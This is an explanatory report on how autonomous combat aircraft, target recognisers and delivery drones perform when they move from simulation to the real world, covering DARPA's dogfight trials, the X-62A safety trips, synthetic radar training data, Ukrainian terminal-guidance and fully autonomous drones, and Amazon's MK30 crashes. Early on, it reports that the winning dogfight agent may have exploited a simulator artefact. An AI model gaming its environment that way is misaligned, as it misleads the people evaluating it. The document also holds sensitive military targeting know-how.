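Lockheed's agent was more cautious than Heron's. It tended to break off its attacks inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next pass, while Heron's kept coming head-on. Pope and colleagues suspect that this caution came from their training, in which they gave both aircraft ten times the normal health for more shooting practice. In the competition, the fight was often over before the better position could help, and Heron won the final 16–4. Pope and colleagues argue that Lockheed's agent would suit real situations where self-preservation matters and head-on attacks are not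 feasible. They had an interest in defending it, but the scoring did favour the riskier tactic.

Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, warned that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed". The Next Web (2020) reports that he also said the agent might have relied on some digital artefact, which would mean it had exploited the simulator.

Even inside the simulator, differences far smaller than those between a real aircraft and its simulated copy could decide a fight. When Pope and colleagues ran their agent on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about 0.000001, probably because of rounding. The agent acted 50 times per simulated second, so the differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team reduced the problem by cutting the agent's inputs to six decimal places and its commands to two.

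### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA had planned to test the agents on small uncrewed aircraft before moving to an F-16. It skipped this stage, saving a year or more, because it could use the X-62A. This is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, three companies and the Johns Hopkins laboratory flew their agents on it at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board.

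In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the new programme manager, Ryan Hefron, says the teams had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He considers this normal for a first move from virtual to live flight. The account does not identify the differences or give figures, so it cannot be used to calculate a performance gap like the one at Fort Devens.

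In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The agents started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finally flew nose-to-nose. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from meeting. They still kept much further apart than those in the simulated final, where Heron's agent had attacked from within 800 feet.

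The safety pilots did not have to switch off the AI during the dogfights, according to Fox Business' *Air Force confirms first successful AI dogfight*. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won. The flights are good evidence that a learned agent can manoeuvre a jet safely near another aircraft under supervision, but they don't show that it would beat a human pilot in the air.

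### How untested software could fly

These flights could be safe even if the agents were unreliable. According to The Air Current, the X-62A has a system of "safety trips", dating from the 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every test as low-risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

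Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. A simpler, trusted system monitors a complex one and overrides it when necessary, so nobody has to prove in advance that the complex system will always behave safely. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term. A version without machine learning has protected F-16s since 2014, taking over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It had saved 13 pilots by the paper's count.

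*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) sets out further precautions for a planned test in which a neural network would fly a wingman in formation. The test system keeps the aircraft well inside its normal limits. Testers plan every scenario and run it in simulation beforehand. They can also replace the lead aircraft with a simulated one to avoid a collision. A human pilot flies the aircraft to and from the test area, so the network never has to take off or land.

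A safety trip ends the experiment, but a later system can correct a dangerous command while the flight continues. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. In simplified form,

$$u=\lambda(m)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\big(1-\lambda(m)\big)\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

Here $u$ is the command that reaches the aircraft and $m$ is its margin to the nearest safety limit. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 when the margin is large and falls smoothly to 0 as the aircraft approaches the limit. A safety trip would instead switch $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 at once.

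The software completed all 14 of its test points on the X-62A in September 2024, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. A human gave the commands in these tests, and a learned agent may respond differently to being overruled. If the agent trained without the blending, the aircraft will respond to its commands in ways that did not occur in training. Developers could avoid this new reality gap by including the blending in the simulator.

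A safety envelope also limits what a test can reveal. It can catch a dangerous dive but not a poor tactical decision or an attack on the wrong aircraft. It also keeps the agent away from the edge of the aircraft's performance, where a simulator's errors may matter most. In combat, a pilot may have good reason to fly close to a limit. The F-16's ground-collision system allows for this by intervening only after a human pilot would have reacted.

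### Reprogramming between flights

DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* adds that the flights took place in three periods and that the teams reprogrammed the agents nearly every day.

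Most aircraft developers could not change flight-critical software this fast, because each new version might endanger the crew. Here the safety trips protected the crew from a bad agent, so a team could fly a new version, see where it differed from the simulation, change it and fly again. Flight testing became part of development, as it had for Swift, whose developers used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot, reports that an ACE team trained a new type of neural network and flew it live within six months.

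The 21 flights were divided among different versions of the AI agents. Even if one unchanged agent had completed 21 independent flights without a failure, its true failure rate could still have been as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. That bound does not apply here because no version flew all 21 flights, and a change that fixes one fault can introduce another. The programme showed that developers can improve an agent quickly through flight tests, but to measure its reliability they would have to stop changing it and fly it many more times.

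### Fights beyond visual range

According to the same test pilot, the X-62A flights left out real-world sensors, contested environments, opponents who don't cooperate, and missions other than air-to-air combat. The agents therefore did not have to find their opponent with the aircraft's own sensors. They would need to do so beyond visual range, where aircraft fight with radar and missiles and may have only a rough idea of where the enemy is.

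DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is working on such fights, with several aircraft on each side and incomplete information. It will use standard F-16s converted under the related VENOM programme. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control.

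The conversion did not change the jet's core software, so other aircraft in the fleet could receive the same kit. By contrast, there is only one X-62A. But James Valpiani, then the programme manager, said "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of modern warfare.

Tests on the X-62A are also getting closer to these conditions. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin tested missile-evasion software on the jet and that the Air Force plans to add a radar. With the radar, testers could see whether an agent can identify a threat from real sensor data, and how it manoeuvres and fires simulated missiles in response.

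Agents still train for these fights mainly in simulation. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains that real flight data are scarce, expensive and often classified. An agent trained this way depends on how accurately the simulator models flight, sensors and weapons. The paper also criticises work on larger formations for rewarding each agent separately. Such a reward contains no information about the agent's allies, so the agent has no direct reason to help them.

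### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force plans to fly semi-autonomous jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), alongside crewed fighters. The first two are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Their software has two layers. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, keeps the aircraft flying. Mission autonomy, the "AI pilot", turns a human operator's instructions into manoeuvres. Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, which flew an agent on the X-62A in 2022, develop the mission layer. Defence Industry Europe's *General Atomics Aeronautical Systems conducts first semi-autonomous flight of YFQ-42A* reports that the Collins software carried out instructions for more than four hours in a February 2026 flight.

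On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed soon after take-off in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and YFQ-42A flights had resumed by 21 May. According to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), the autopilot was a new, high-performance design.

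The fault was in the autopilot, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) describes as separate from the mission software. The crash is therefore not evidence against the AI pilot, but it does show that the mission software depends on an accurate autopilot. General Atomics did not explain in its statement how the miscalculation arose, so it is unclear whether better simulation would have revealed it.

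Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, told Defense One (2026) that the response to the crash supported the decision to accept risk in testing instead of in operation. This makes sense for faults that can appear on a test range, such as a wrong weight, especially when nobody is on board. But tests reveal an aircraft's weaknesses to jamming or deception only if the testers try to jam or deceive it.

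The tests are becoming more realistic. During the YFQ-42A's pause, ordinary airmen rather than engineers or test pilots flew several YFQ-44A sorties from Edwards. That is a step towards an operational test, in which ordinary users try a system under conditions meant to resemble real use. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that CCAs would join crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag. In October, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported that an F-22 had directed a YFQ-44A in flight.

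The Air Force wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, according to *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026). Their performance in combat is still unknown. The test closest to combat so far came shortly before December 2026, when a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. The target was digital, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). The test showed that the aircraft could release a real missile from its internal weapons bay, but no enemy aircraft was there to jam the missile, evade it or shoot back.

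## Target recognition that failed when the view changed

In the AlphaDogfight simulator, each agent received its opponent's exact position, but a drone that attacks ground vehicles usually has to find them in camera or radar images, a task called target recognition. The program that does this, a recogniser, learns from labelled images and gives a confidence with each answer, such as "missile launcher, 90%". It can fail when an image shows a familiar object from an unfamiliar direction, and its confidence may stay high when it does.

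### The Air Force test

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target recogniser that failed when the view changed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the recogniser first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy fell to about 25%, but its confidence was about 90%.

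The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show which change caused the failure. Simpson's 25% was a spoken estimate ("maybe about"), given without the number of images tested. He was describing a test, although Air Force Times later reported the figure as accuracy "in real conditions".

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, told Defense One that target-recognition systems become brittle when they are trained on too many images of one type or vantage point and too few of others. A missile launcher's wheels, cab and raised tube are visible from the side, but most of these features disappear from above, leaving a long rectangle much like a lorry.

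### Why the confidence stayed high

A recogniser is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the answers to which it gives 90% confidence, 90% should be correct:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=c)=c$$

Calibration is different from accuracy. A recogniser that was right 25% of the time and reported 25% confidence would be inaccurate but perfectly calibrated, and its users would know to ignore it. In the Air Force test, a user who trusted the reported confidence would have expected 10 errors in every 100 answers and got about 75.

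Simpson did not explain how the program calculated its confidence, but most neural-network classifiers use the softmax formula:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the network's score for category $k$, $p_k$ is the confidence in that category, and the sum runs over all the categories the network has learned. The confidence depends only on the differences between scores. If a clear side view scores 8.2 for "launcher" and 6.0 for "lorry", the confidence in "launcher" is 90%. An unfamiliar view from above might match both categories badly and score 2.2 and 0, but the difference is the same, so the confidence is still 90%. The formula divides all the confidence among the known categories and leaves none for the possibility that the picture resembles nothing in the training data.

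Developers can correct a network's confidence scores by comparing them with its accuracy on labelled pictures. That correction holds for pictures of the same kind. Correcting the scores for overhead views would require labelled overhead pictures, and with enough of those, developers could have trained the network to recognise targets from above.

False confidence also undermines a common safeguard, in which software sends its low-confidence answers to a person for review. If the person reviews only answers with confidence below 80%, most of the errors in a case like this one would go unchecked.

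### Why recognisers learn from synthetic images

Military developers often cannot photograph more enemy missiles the way developers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians. Defense One points out that they may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) notes that existing collections are often small and sensitive because they show rare events or restricted equipment.

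Developers usually substitute synthetic images. They place a detailed 3D model of a vehicle in a virtual landscape and can render it from any direction, in any light. Because the software places the vehicle, it can label each image automatically. Generative image models can now also produce such images.

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) reviews earlier work that found clear gains when developers added synthetic images to real training images. But it reports that detectors trained only on synthetic images often do significantly worse on real ones, partly because the backgrounds and scene composition differ.

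### From 91% to 49% on radar images

Radar target recognition is a well-measured example. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path into an image of the ground. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, and the pattern changes greatly with the direction of view. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can collect enough real images for training, because the set would have to cover every vehicle from every direction, with its turret turned and its fuel tanks on or off, on different ground and with different radars.

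SAMPLE, a public dataset from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, contains about 1,300 real radar images of ten types of vehicle, each paired with a simulated copy. Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks on the simulated copies alone, and their best method identified 91% of the real vehicles.

In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) argued that this test was too easy. SAMPLE's makers had modelled the exact vehicles the radar had measured, using notes and photographs from the measurement campaign. They had also shifted the real images to line up each vehicle with its simulated copy, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is.

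The researchers undid the alignment and added real images of other variants of the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle. The best accuracy fell to 49%.

They then made a harder and more realistic test by simulating new training images from 3D models found on the internet. These models had mistakes like those an army might make about an enemy's equipment. One truck was 40 cm too long and had no front winch, and a bulldozer's blade was in the wrong position. The real test images came from MSTAR, an older dataset that shows the vehicles from all sides.

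| Simulated training images | Real test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Models of the measured vehicles | SAMPLE, aligned | 91% |
| Models of the measured vehicles | SAMPLE, not aligned, extra variants | 49% |
| The same, shifted at random | SAMPLE, not aligned, extra variants | 66% |
| Models from the internet | MSTAR | 27% |
| The same, shifted at random | MSTAR | 54% |
| The same, with the researchers' full method | MSTAR | 75% |

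The method that had reached 91% on SAMPLE scored only 20% on MSTAR before the random shifts. Guessing among ten types would be right 10% of the time. The training runs had all gone normally, so a developer without real test images would have had no warning.

The full method combines domain randomisation with adversarial training. For each round of training, the computer randomly changed the radar's resolution and noise, the brightness of the ground and the vehicle's position, and deleted some of the vehicle's brightest points. Adversarial training then altered each image $x$ in the direction that most increased the network's error:

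$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x,y)\rVert_2}$$

Here $L(x,y)$ is the error on image $x$ with correct label $y$, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the error increases fastest, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the change. A network trained on the altered images $x'$ cannot rely on fine details that a small disturbance would destroy.

Adversarial training added 16 percentage points. Randomisation added 25 points compared with a bad guess at the brightness of the ground, and 7 points compared with a good one. Developers of a real system would not know whether their guess was good or bad.

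Identification rates averaged 75% but varied widely between vehicles. The networks identified 96% of the 2S1 self-propelled guns and only 48% of the BRDM-2 scout cars.

Networks trained on real images can also lose accuracy when the vehicle variant changes. Those trained on real images of one T-72 identified that variant 93% of the time but other variants only 72% of the time. The researchers' synthetic training reached 77% on the T-72 across all variants. This comparison covers only two types of vehicle, but it suggests that some of the loss comes from learning one example too closely, whether real or simulated.

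By 2025, accuracy on MSTAR had risen to almost 88%. Camus and colleagues combined images from two simulators that use the same 3D models but calculate the echoes differently. One searches the model for standard shapes that reflect radar strongly, such as two plates at right angles, and the other traces individual rays as they bounce. The researchers expected the simulators' simplifications to partly offset each other.

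Both papers trained on views from 16 to 18 degrees below the horizontal and tested at 15 degrees. In the Air Force test, the view changed from oblique to nearly vertical. An accuracy of 88% after a one-degree change is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a recogniser would be after such a large change.

### Choosing a recogniser with synthetic drone images

Synthetic images can also mislead a buyer who uses them to compare finished recognisers. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether recognisers rank in the same order on synthetic drone images as on real ones.

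In their first case, four systems had to find debris on roads. The team collected 76 real drone images and made 200 synthetic ones by having an image generator add debris to frames from real drone videos. People checked and labelled the results. The score was

$$F_1=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of objects found correctly, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of objects missed. All four systems scored lower on the synthetic images, but their order did not change. The best system also stayed the same when the team repeatedly drew random subsets of the images.

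The second case compared four detectors of people and vehicles on 1,610 real images and 446 synthetic ones from a different generator. All four scored higher on the synthetic images, and three of the six pairs of detectors changed order. A different detector also came first, so a buyer with only the synthetic images would have chosen a different product.

Zhi and colleagues did not calculate margins of error for the second case, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. The synthetic images also showed different scenes, such as illegal fishing and water rescues. But the team found that the company's synthetic images contained too few small objects, which matters for any drone because objects look small from a distance.

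### How terminal guidance works

In Ukraine, a person does the hardest part of recognition for most attack drones. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video from its camera. Radio jamming often cuts the video link near the end of the flight, so developers have added terminal guidance, onboard steering that takes over once the pilot has chosen a target.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes this kind of module as an add-on that fits many kinds of drone and consists of a compact chip with software and sometimes its own camera. One widely used module is the TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. RBC-Ukraine puts its price at $50 to $100.

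The pilot flies towards the target area and selects an object on the screen. The module stores that part of the image and looks for it in each new frame. A simple tracker chooses the position where the new image differs least from the stored one:

$$\hat{u}_t=\arg\min_{u}\sum_{v}\big(I_t(u+v)-P(v)\big)^2$$

$P$ is the stored patch, $I_t$ is the image at time $t$, $u$ is a candidate position and $v$ runs over the pixels of the patch. The module then steers to keep the object in the right place in the image. If the link drops, the drone keeps flying towards the object without the pilot. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the TFL-1 can do this over the last 500 metres. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video, intercepted by Russian forces, from a Ukrainian drone that locked on to its target and continued after losing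 its signal.

A tracker of this kind needs no training pictures and can follow a bunker as easily as a tank. It cannot make the Air Force recogniser's mistake, because it does not identify anything. But it follows a target by comparing pixels with a stored patch, so it can lose a vehicle that drives from sunlight into shadow. The vehicle's pixels darken, and a piece of sunlit road may then match the patch better than the vehicle does.

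Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that shadows and lines of trees break such locks. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, said that his company's software instead recognises the target itself as the target passes through shadows and trees. This approach again requires training pictures, so the software may fail when it sees a target from an unfamiliar view. The TFL-1 offers both approaches, with a manual tracking mode and a mode that uses a neural network for armoured vehicles.

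Range limits both. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ covers about $fW/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. For a picture 720 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, $f$ is 360, so a vehicle 6 metres long covers about 4 pixels at 500 metres and 22 at 100 metres. Unless the camera has a narrower view, a lock at the far end of the TFL-1's range depends on very little detail.

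### What the makers' success rates count

Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that, in preliminary results, one brigade's drones hit their final targets 80% of the time with his products, up from 20%. The Fourth Law also claims a hit rate of around 80% in combat and two to four times as many successful missions, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

These are the maker's figures, and they come without the number of flights or a definition of an attempt. If an attempt is a launch, an 80% hit rate means 80 hits per 100 launches. If it is an attack that begins with a successful lock, and only, say, 60 of 100 drones get that far, the same rate means 48 hits per 100 launches. Both could be good results, but a commander needs to know which one applies to decide how many drones to send.

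An improvement is plausible in either case, because a drone that used to fall when its link failed can now finish the attack. A unit could measure how much the module adds by flying drones with and without it against similar targets in the same weeks.

### Weather, camouflage and decoys

In a demonstration in western Ukraine, an expensive reconnaissance drone, the V-BAT, photographed a parked car from every angle. It sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, the D4, which had to find the car with its own camera. This addresses the Air Force's problem by giving the second drone examples of the target from many directions. But soon after launch, light rain blurred the D4's camera, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes. It recovered without the operators intervening and found the car, the Kyiv Independent reports.

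Bad weather also affects larger systems such as Maven, an American targeting system that analyses satellite and drone images. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in poor conditions such as bad weather.

Seasons change the background behind every vehicle, which probably matters because recognisers can learn backgrounds as well as vehicles. In MSTAR, the training and test images show the same vehicles on the same ground, and Camus and colleagues warn that networks may use the ground to identify the vehicle. A recogniser that has learned to associate tanks with green fields could do worse in snow. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that people still have to modify and retrain the models for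 new or complex environments.

Camouflage is meant to cause the same failure. Ihor Matviyuk, a director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. He considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. The company leaves the decision to strike to a human operator.

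Decoys exploit the opposite error. A good dummy tank has the features that a recogniser has learned to associate with tanks, so better training on tanks may make the recogniser more likely to mistake the dummy for one. Camouflaging the real tanks makes this worse. Suppose an area contains ten camouflaged tanks and ten dummies in the open, and the recogniser detects five of the tanks and nine of the dummies. Only five of its 14 detections (36%) are real tanks, and its confidence could be high for all 14.

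Developers can add pictures of known decoys to the training data, or use a thermal camera to check for a warm engine. The enemy can then build a different decoy or add a heater. Decoys were still a concern in October 2026, when LB.ua asked The Fourth Law's communications director whether they can fool AI guidance (*Спинити розвиток уже неможливо*, 2026).

### Footage from the front

Ukraine can ease the shortage of real images with footage its drones have recorded of the war since 2022. Brave1, the government's defence-technology platform, shares footage with developers through a service called Dataroom. More than 100 companies have access, according to a June 2026 post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The post describes thermal and ordinary video of aerial targets, by day and night and in all weather, for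 training interceptors.

Such footage shows the enemy's real equipment, in real weather and from the angles at which drones approach. Most of Ukraine's archive comes from cheap analogue cameras, says Kate Bondar of CSIS, a US think tank. This is partly an advantage, because many attack drones carry similar cameras, so their pictures resemble the training footage. But the pictures lack detail, and Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that a recogniser can distinguish a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

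The archive is also biased towards vehicles that pilots found. A well-hidden vehicle may appear in the footage without anyone labelling it. A recogniser trained and tested on these labels could score well and still miss hidden vehicles, and the test might count a correct detection of one as a false alarm. Adding synthetic images of camouflaged vehicles could help, because the developer knows where each vehicle is.

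### The autonomous test disclosed in June 2026

With terminal guidance, a person normally chooses the target. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the chief executive of Aero Center, disclosed a test from two years earlier in which drones chose their own. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switched to a mode nicknamed Terminator, searching an area and attacking whatever targets they found. Tom's Hardware reports that the drones had no radio link and sent back no video. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

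The test could not establish Kokhanovskyy's claim about the drones, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The inspection gives a rough value for $TP$, the number of targets correctly attacked, but no count of the vehicles and soldiers the drones missed ($FN$) or of attacks on trees, wrecks or other false targets ($FP$). Even the hit rate per launch is unknown, because several drones may have struck the same target, or one drone may have hit both the truck and the soldiers. Without video, the link between a particular drone and a particular death is an inference.

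InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) also notes that it is unclear how well the drones chose and attacked targets compared with human pilots. Onboard recorders would not have helped, since the drones destroyed themselves. A safer way to measure target selection would be to fly the same software over a range with known vehicles, dummies and stand-ins for civilians, and have it mark targets without attacking them. The results would include false alarms, but they would apply only to the views, weather and camouflage on that range.

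Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine prohibits drones from making the final decision to attack people, although officials were discussing looser rules with companies. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov nevertheless expects the next step in the war to be cheap drones that find and destroy targets themselves, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov* (2026).

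Russia may already be using drones that choose their own targets. On 6 July, a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua reports that an analysis of the debris showed the drone had used an AI system to choose its own target. We can't tell from this finding alone whether the software mistook the petrol station for something else or correctly recognised a kind of target that its makers had included.

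## Amazon's delivery drones and a software update that failed in light rain

Amazon's delivery drones fly in easier conditions than attack drones. Nobody jams them or hides from them, and Amazon chooses the routes and can stop flights in a storm. The current model, the MK30, takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises on wings at about 67 miles an hour (108 km/h) and lands without a pilot steering it. It began delivering to customers in Arizona and Texas in November 2024. A month later, two MK30s shut down their own motors in mid-air at the company's test site in Pendleton, Oregon.

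### Two drones that stopped their motors in the air

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) carries Bloomberg's reconstruction of two drone crashes from US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documents. On the morning of 16 December 2024, an MK30 dropped a package at a mock house and flew back to its landing pad. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres).

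The drones measured their height with lidar, which sends a laser pulse downwards and times the echo:

$$h=\frac{ct}{2}$$

Here $h$ is the height, $c$ the speed of light and $t$ the time until the echo returns. From 66 metres, the echo takes 0.44 millionths of a second. An echo from a raindrop half a metre below the sensor takes 1/132 of that time, so if the software processes it as an echo from the ground, it will calculate that the drone has almost landed.

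According to DroneDJ (2025), a software update had made the lidar more sensitive. A more sensitive receiver picks up fainter echoes, probably including those from raindrops. Bloomberg reports more generally that the NTSB concluded the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain. The software then registered the drones as being on the ground and switched off the motors, as it should after a real landing.

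Sources disagree about whether rain played a part. The NTSB's probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", followed by a loss of engine power. It does not mention rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. My guess is only that a light shower could have crossed the test site without reaching a weather station. The evidence that rain triggered the fault is weaker than the evidence against the update, which is strong.

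Amazon says trials at its closed site are meant to push the aircraft to its limits. That reasonably explains some accidents, such as a collision between two drones in September 2024 during tests with a failed engine. It is a weaker explanation here if rain was the trigger, because Amazon had earlier said it had tested the MK30 for light rain.

### Why the earlier rain tests no longer counted

Amazon's statement may well have been true of the software it had tested. But once the update changed the lidar's response, those tests no longer showed how the drone would behave in rain.

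Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change to check that what used to work still works. Repeating every test after each update would take too long, so engineers trace what depends on the changed part and repeat only the tests that cover those parts. In the MK30, the lidar affected the height estimate, which affected the landing decision, which could stop the motors. After a change to the lidar, earlier tests of wing strength would still be valid, but tests of landing and of flight in rain, fog or dust would have to be repeated.

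Developers can do much of this work on the ground. They can run the new software on lidar recordings from earlier rainy flights, as the Delft racing team did with recordings of its failed flights, and check whether it ever detects a landing while the drone is still in the air. However, if the old software discarded faint echoes before saving the data, the recordings cannot show how the new software would treat them, and developers have to spray water in front of a real sensor to find out.

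Flight tests are still necessary. By the 3/*n* rule, each new version would need about 300 failure-free flights in rain to show that its failure rate in those conditions is below 1%.

FLYING reports that Amazon was testing a software upgrade when the two drones crashed, so the fault appeared at a test site, away from customers' homes. Test flights of new software are risky for any drone. CHIRP, a British aviation safety programme, describes an April 2024 accident in which a Malloy T005 drone climbed and veered off course during a flight to validate updated flight-control software. The drone was damaged beyond economic repair.

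Amazon had a related problem in Arizona. It paused all customer deliveries on 17 January 2025, and Chain Store Age's *Amazon resumes drone deliveries* reports that the company had found dust around Phoenix could interfere with an altitude sensor. Amazon discovered this only after it began flying in the desert, so the problem is an example of the gap between test range and operation.

Amazon denied that the December crashes were the "primary reason" for the pause. This may be true, but the distinction matters little for safety, because both problems affected how the drone measured its height. Amazon also told IoT World Today (2025) that the drone's overall architecture had performed as expected, which is hard to reconcile with two drones switching off all their motors at around 200 feet.

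### The missing contact switches

The previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that the ground pushes in when the drone lands. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the MK27 registered a landing only if two of these three sensors detected it. Under that rule, a false lidar reading could not have stopped the motors on its own, because both switches would have shown that the drone was still in the air.

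Amazon left the switches off the MK30 and has not explained why. Bloomberg suggests cost and weight as possible reasons. One source also pointed out that the MK27 was designed to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops its packages from about 13 feet (4 metres). According to the FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), the MK30 touches the ground only at its base, except in emergency landings. Every normal flight still ends with a landing, which the software has to recognise.

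Amazon called Bloomberg's report "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and now combined several sensor inputs, so that a wrong lidar reading could no longer cause an accident. Kudrna declined to describe how this worked.

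Amazon has a point, because switches can fail too. If mud jammed both prongs in the pushed-in position, they would outvote a correct lidar and stop the motors in the air. But if Bloomberg's source described the MK27's voting rule correctly, the switches would have protected against the December fault. Amazon's later changes also suggest that the MK30 needed a better check on its lidar.

Developers can add such a check without switches. For example, air pressure is roughly 8 hectopascals lower at a height of 66 metres than on the ground, a difference that even a cheap pressure sensor can detect. Software could keep the motors running if the pressure reading indicated that the drone was still well above its landing pad.

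### When backups fail together

A backup helps most when its errors have different causes from the main sensor's. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several parts at once, including parts meant to back each other up.

Consider two height sensors, with invented figures. Each one wrongly indicates a landing once in 10,000 flights. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same flight once in 100 million. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects both, such as rain. Then

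$$P(\text{both wrong})=\beta p+\big[(1-\beta)p\big]^2$$

where $p$ is the error rate of each sensor and $\beta$ is the share of errors with a common cause. With $p=1/10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$, the first term is one in 100,000 and the second is less than one in 100 million. The common cause has made a joint error about 1,000 times as likely.

Amazon says its drones now make nearly 6,000 flights a day. At that rate, an error that occurs once in 100 million flights would happen about every 46 years, and one that occurs once in 100,000 flights would happen about every 17 days. A third sensor of the same type would hardly help, because the shared errors would affect it too. A different type of sensor can reduce $\beta$.

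The UK's air accident investigators (AAIB, 2025) examined the crash in Britain of a Phoenix Wings Orca delivery drone on its sixth consecutive flight. A safety pilot's hand controller was still set to "disarm", and when the drone came within range, a software bug allowed that setting to cut power to the motors. This also disabled the emergency parachute, and the drone fell from 60 metres.

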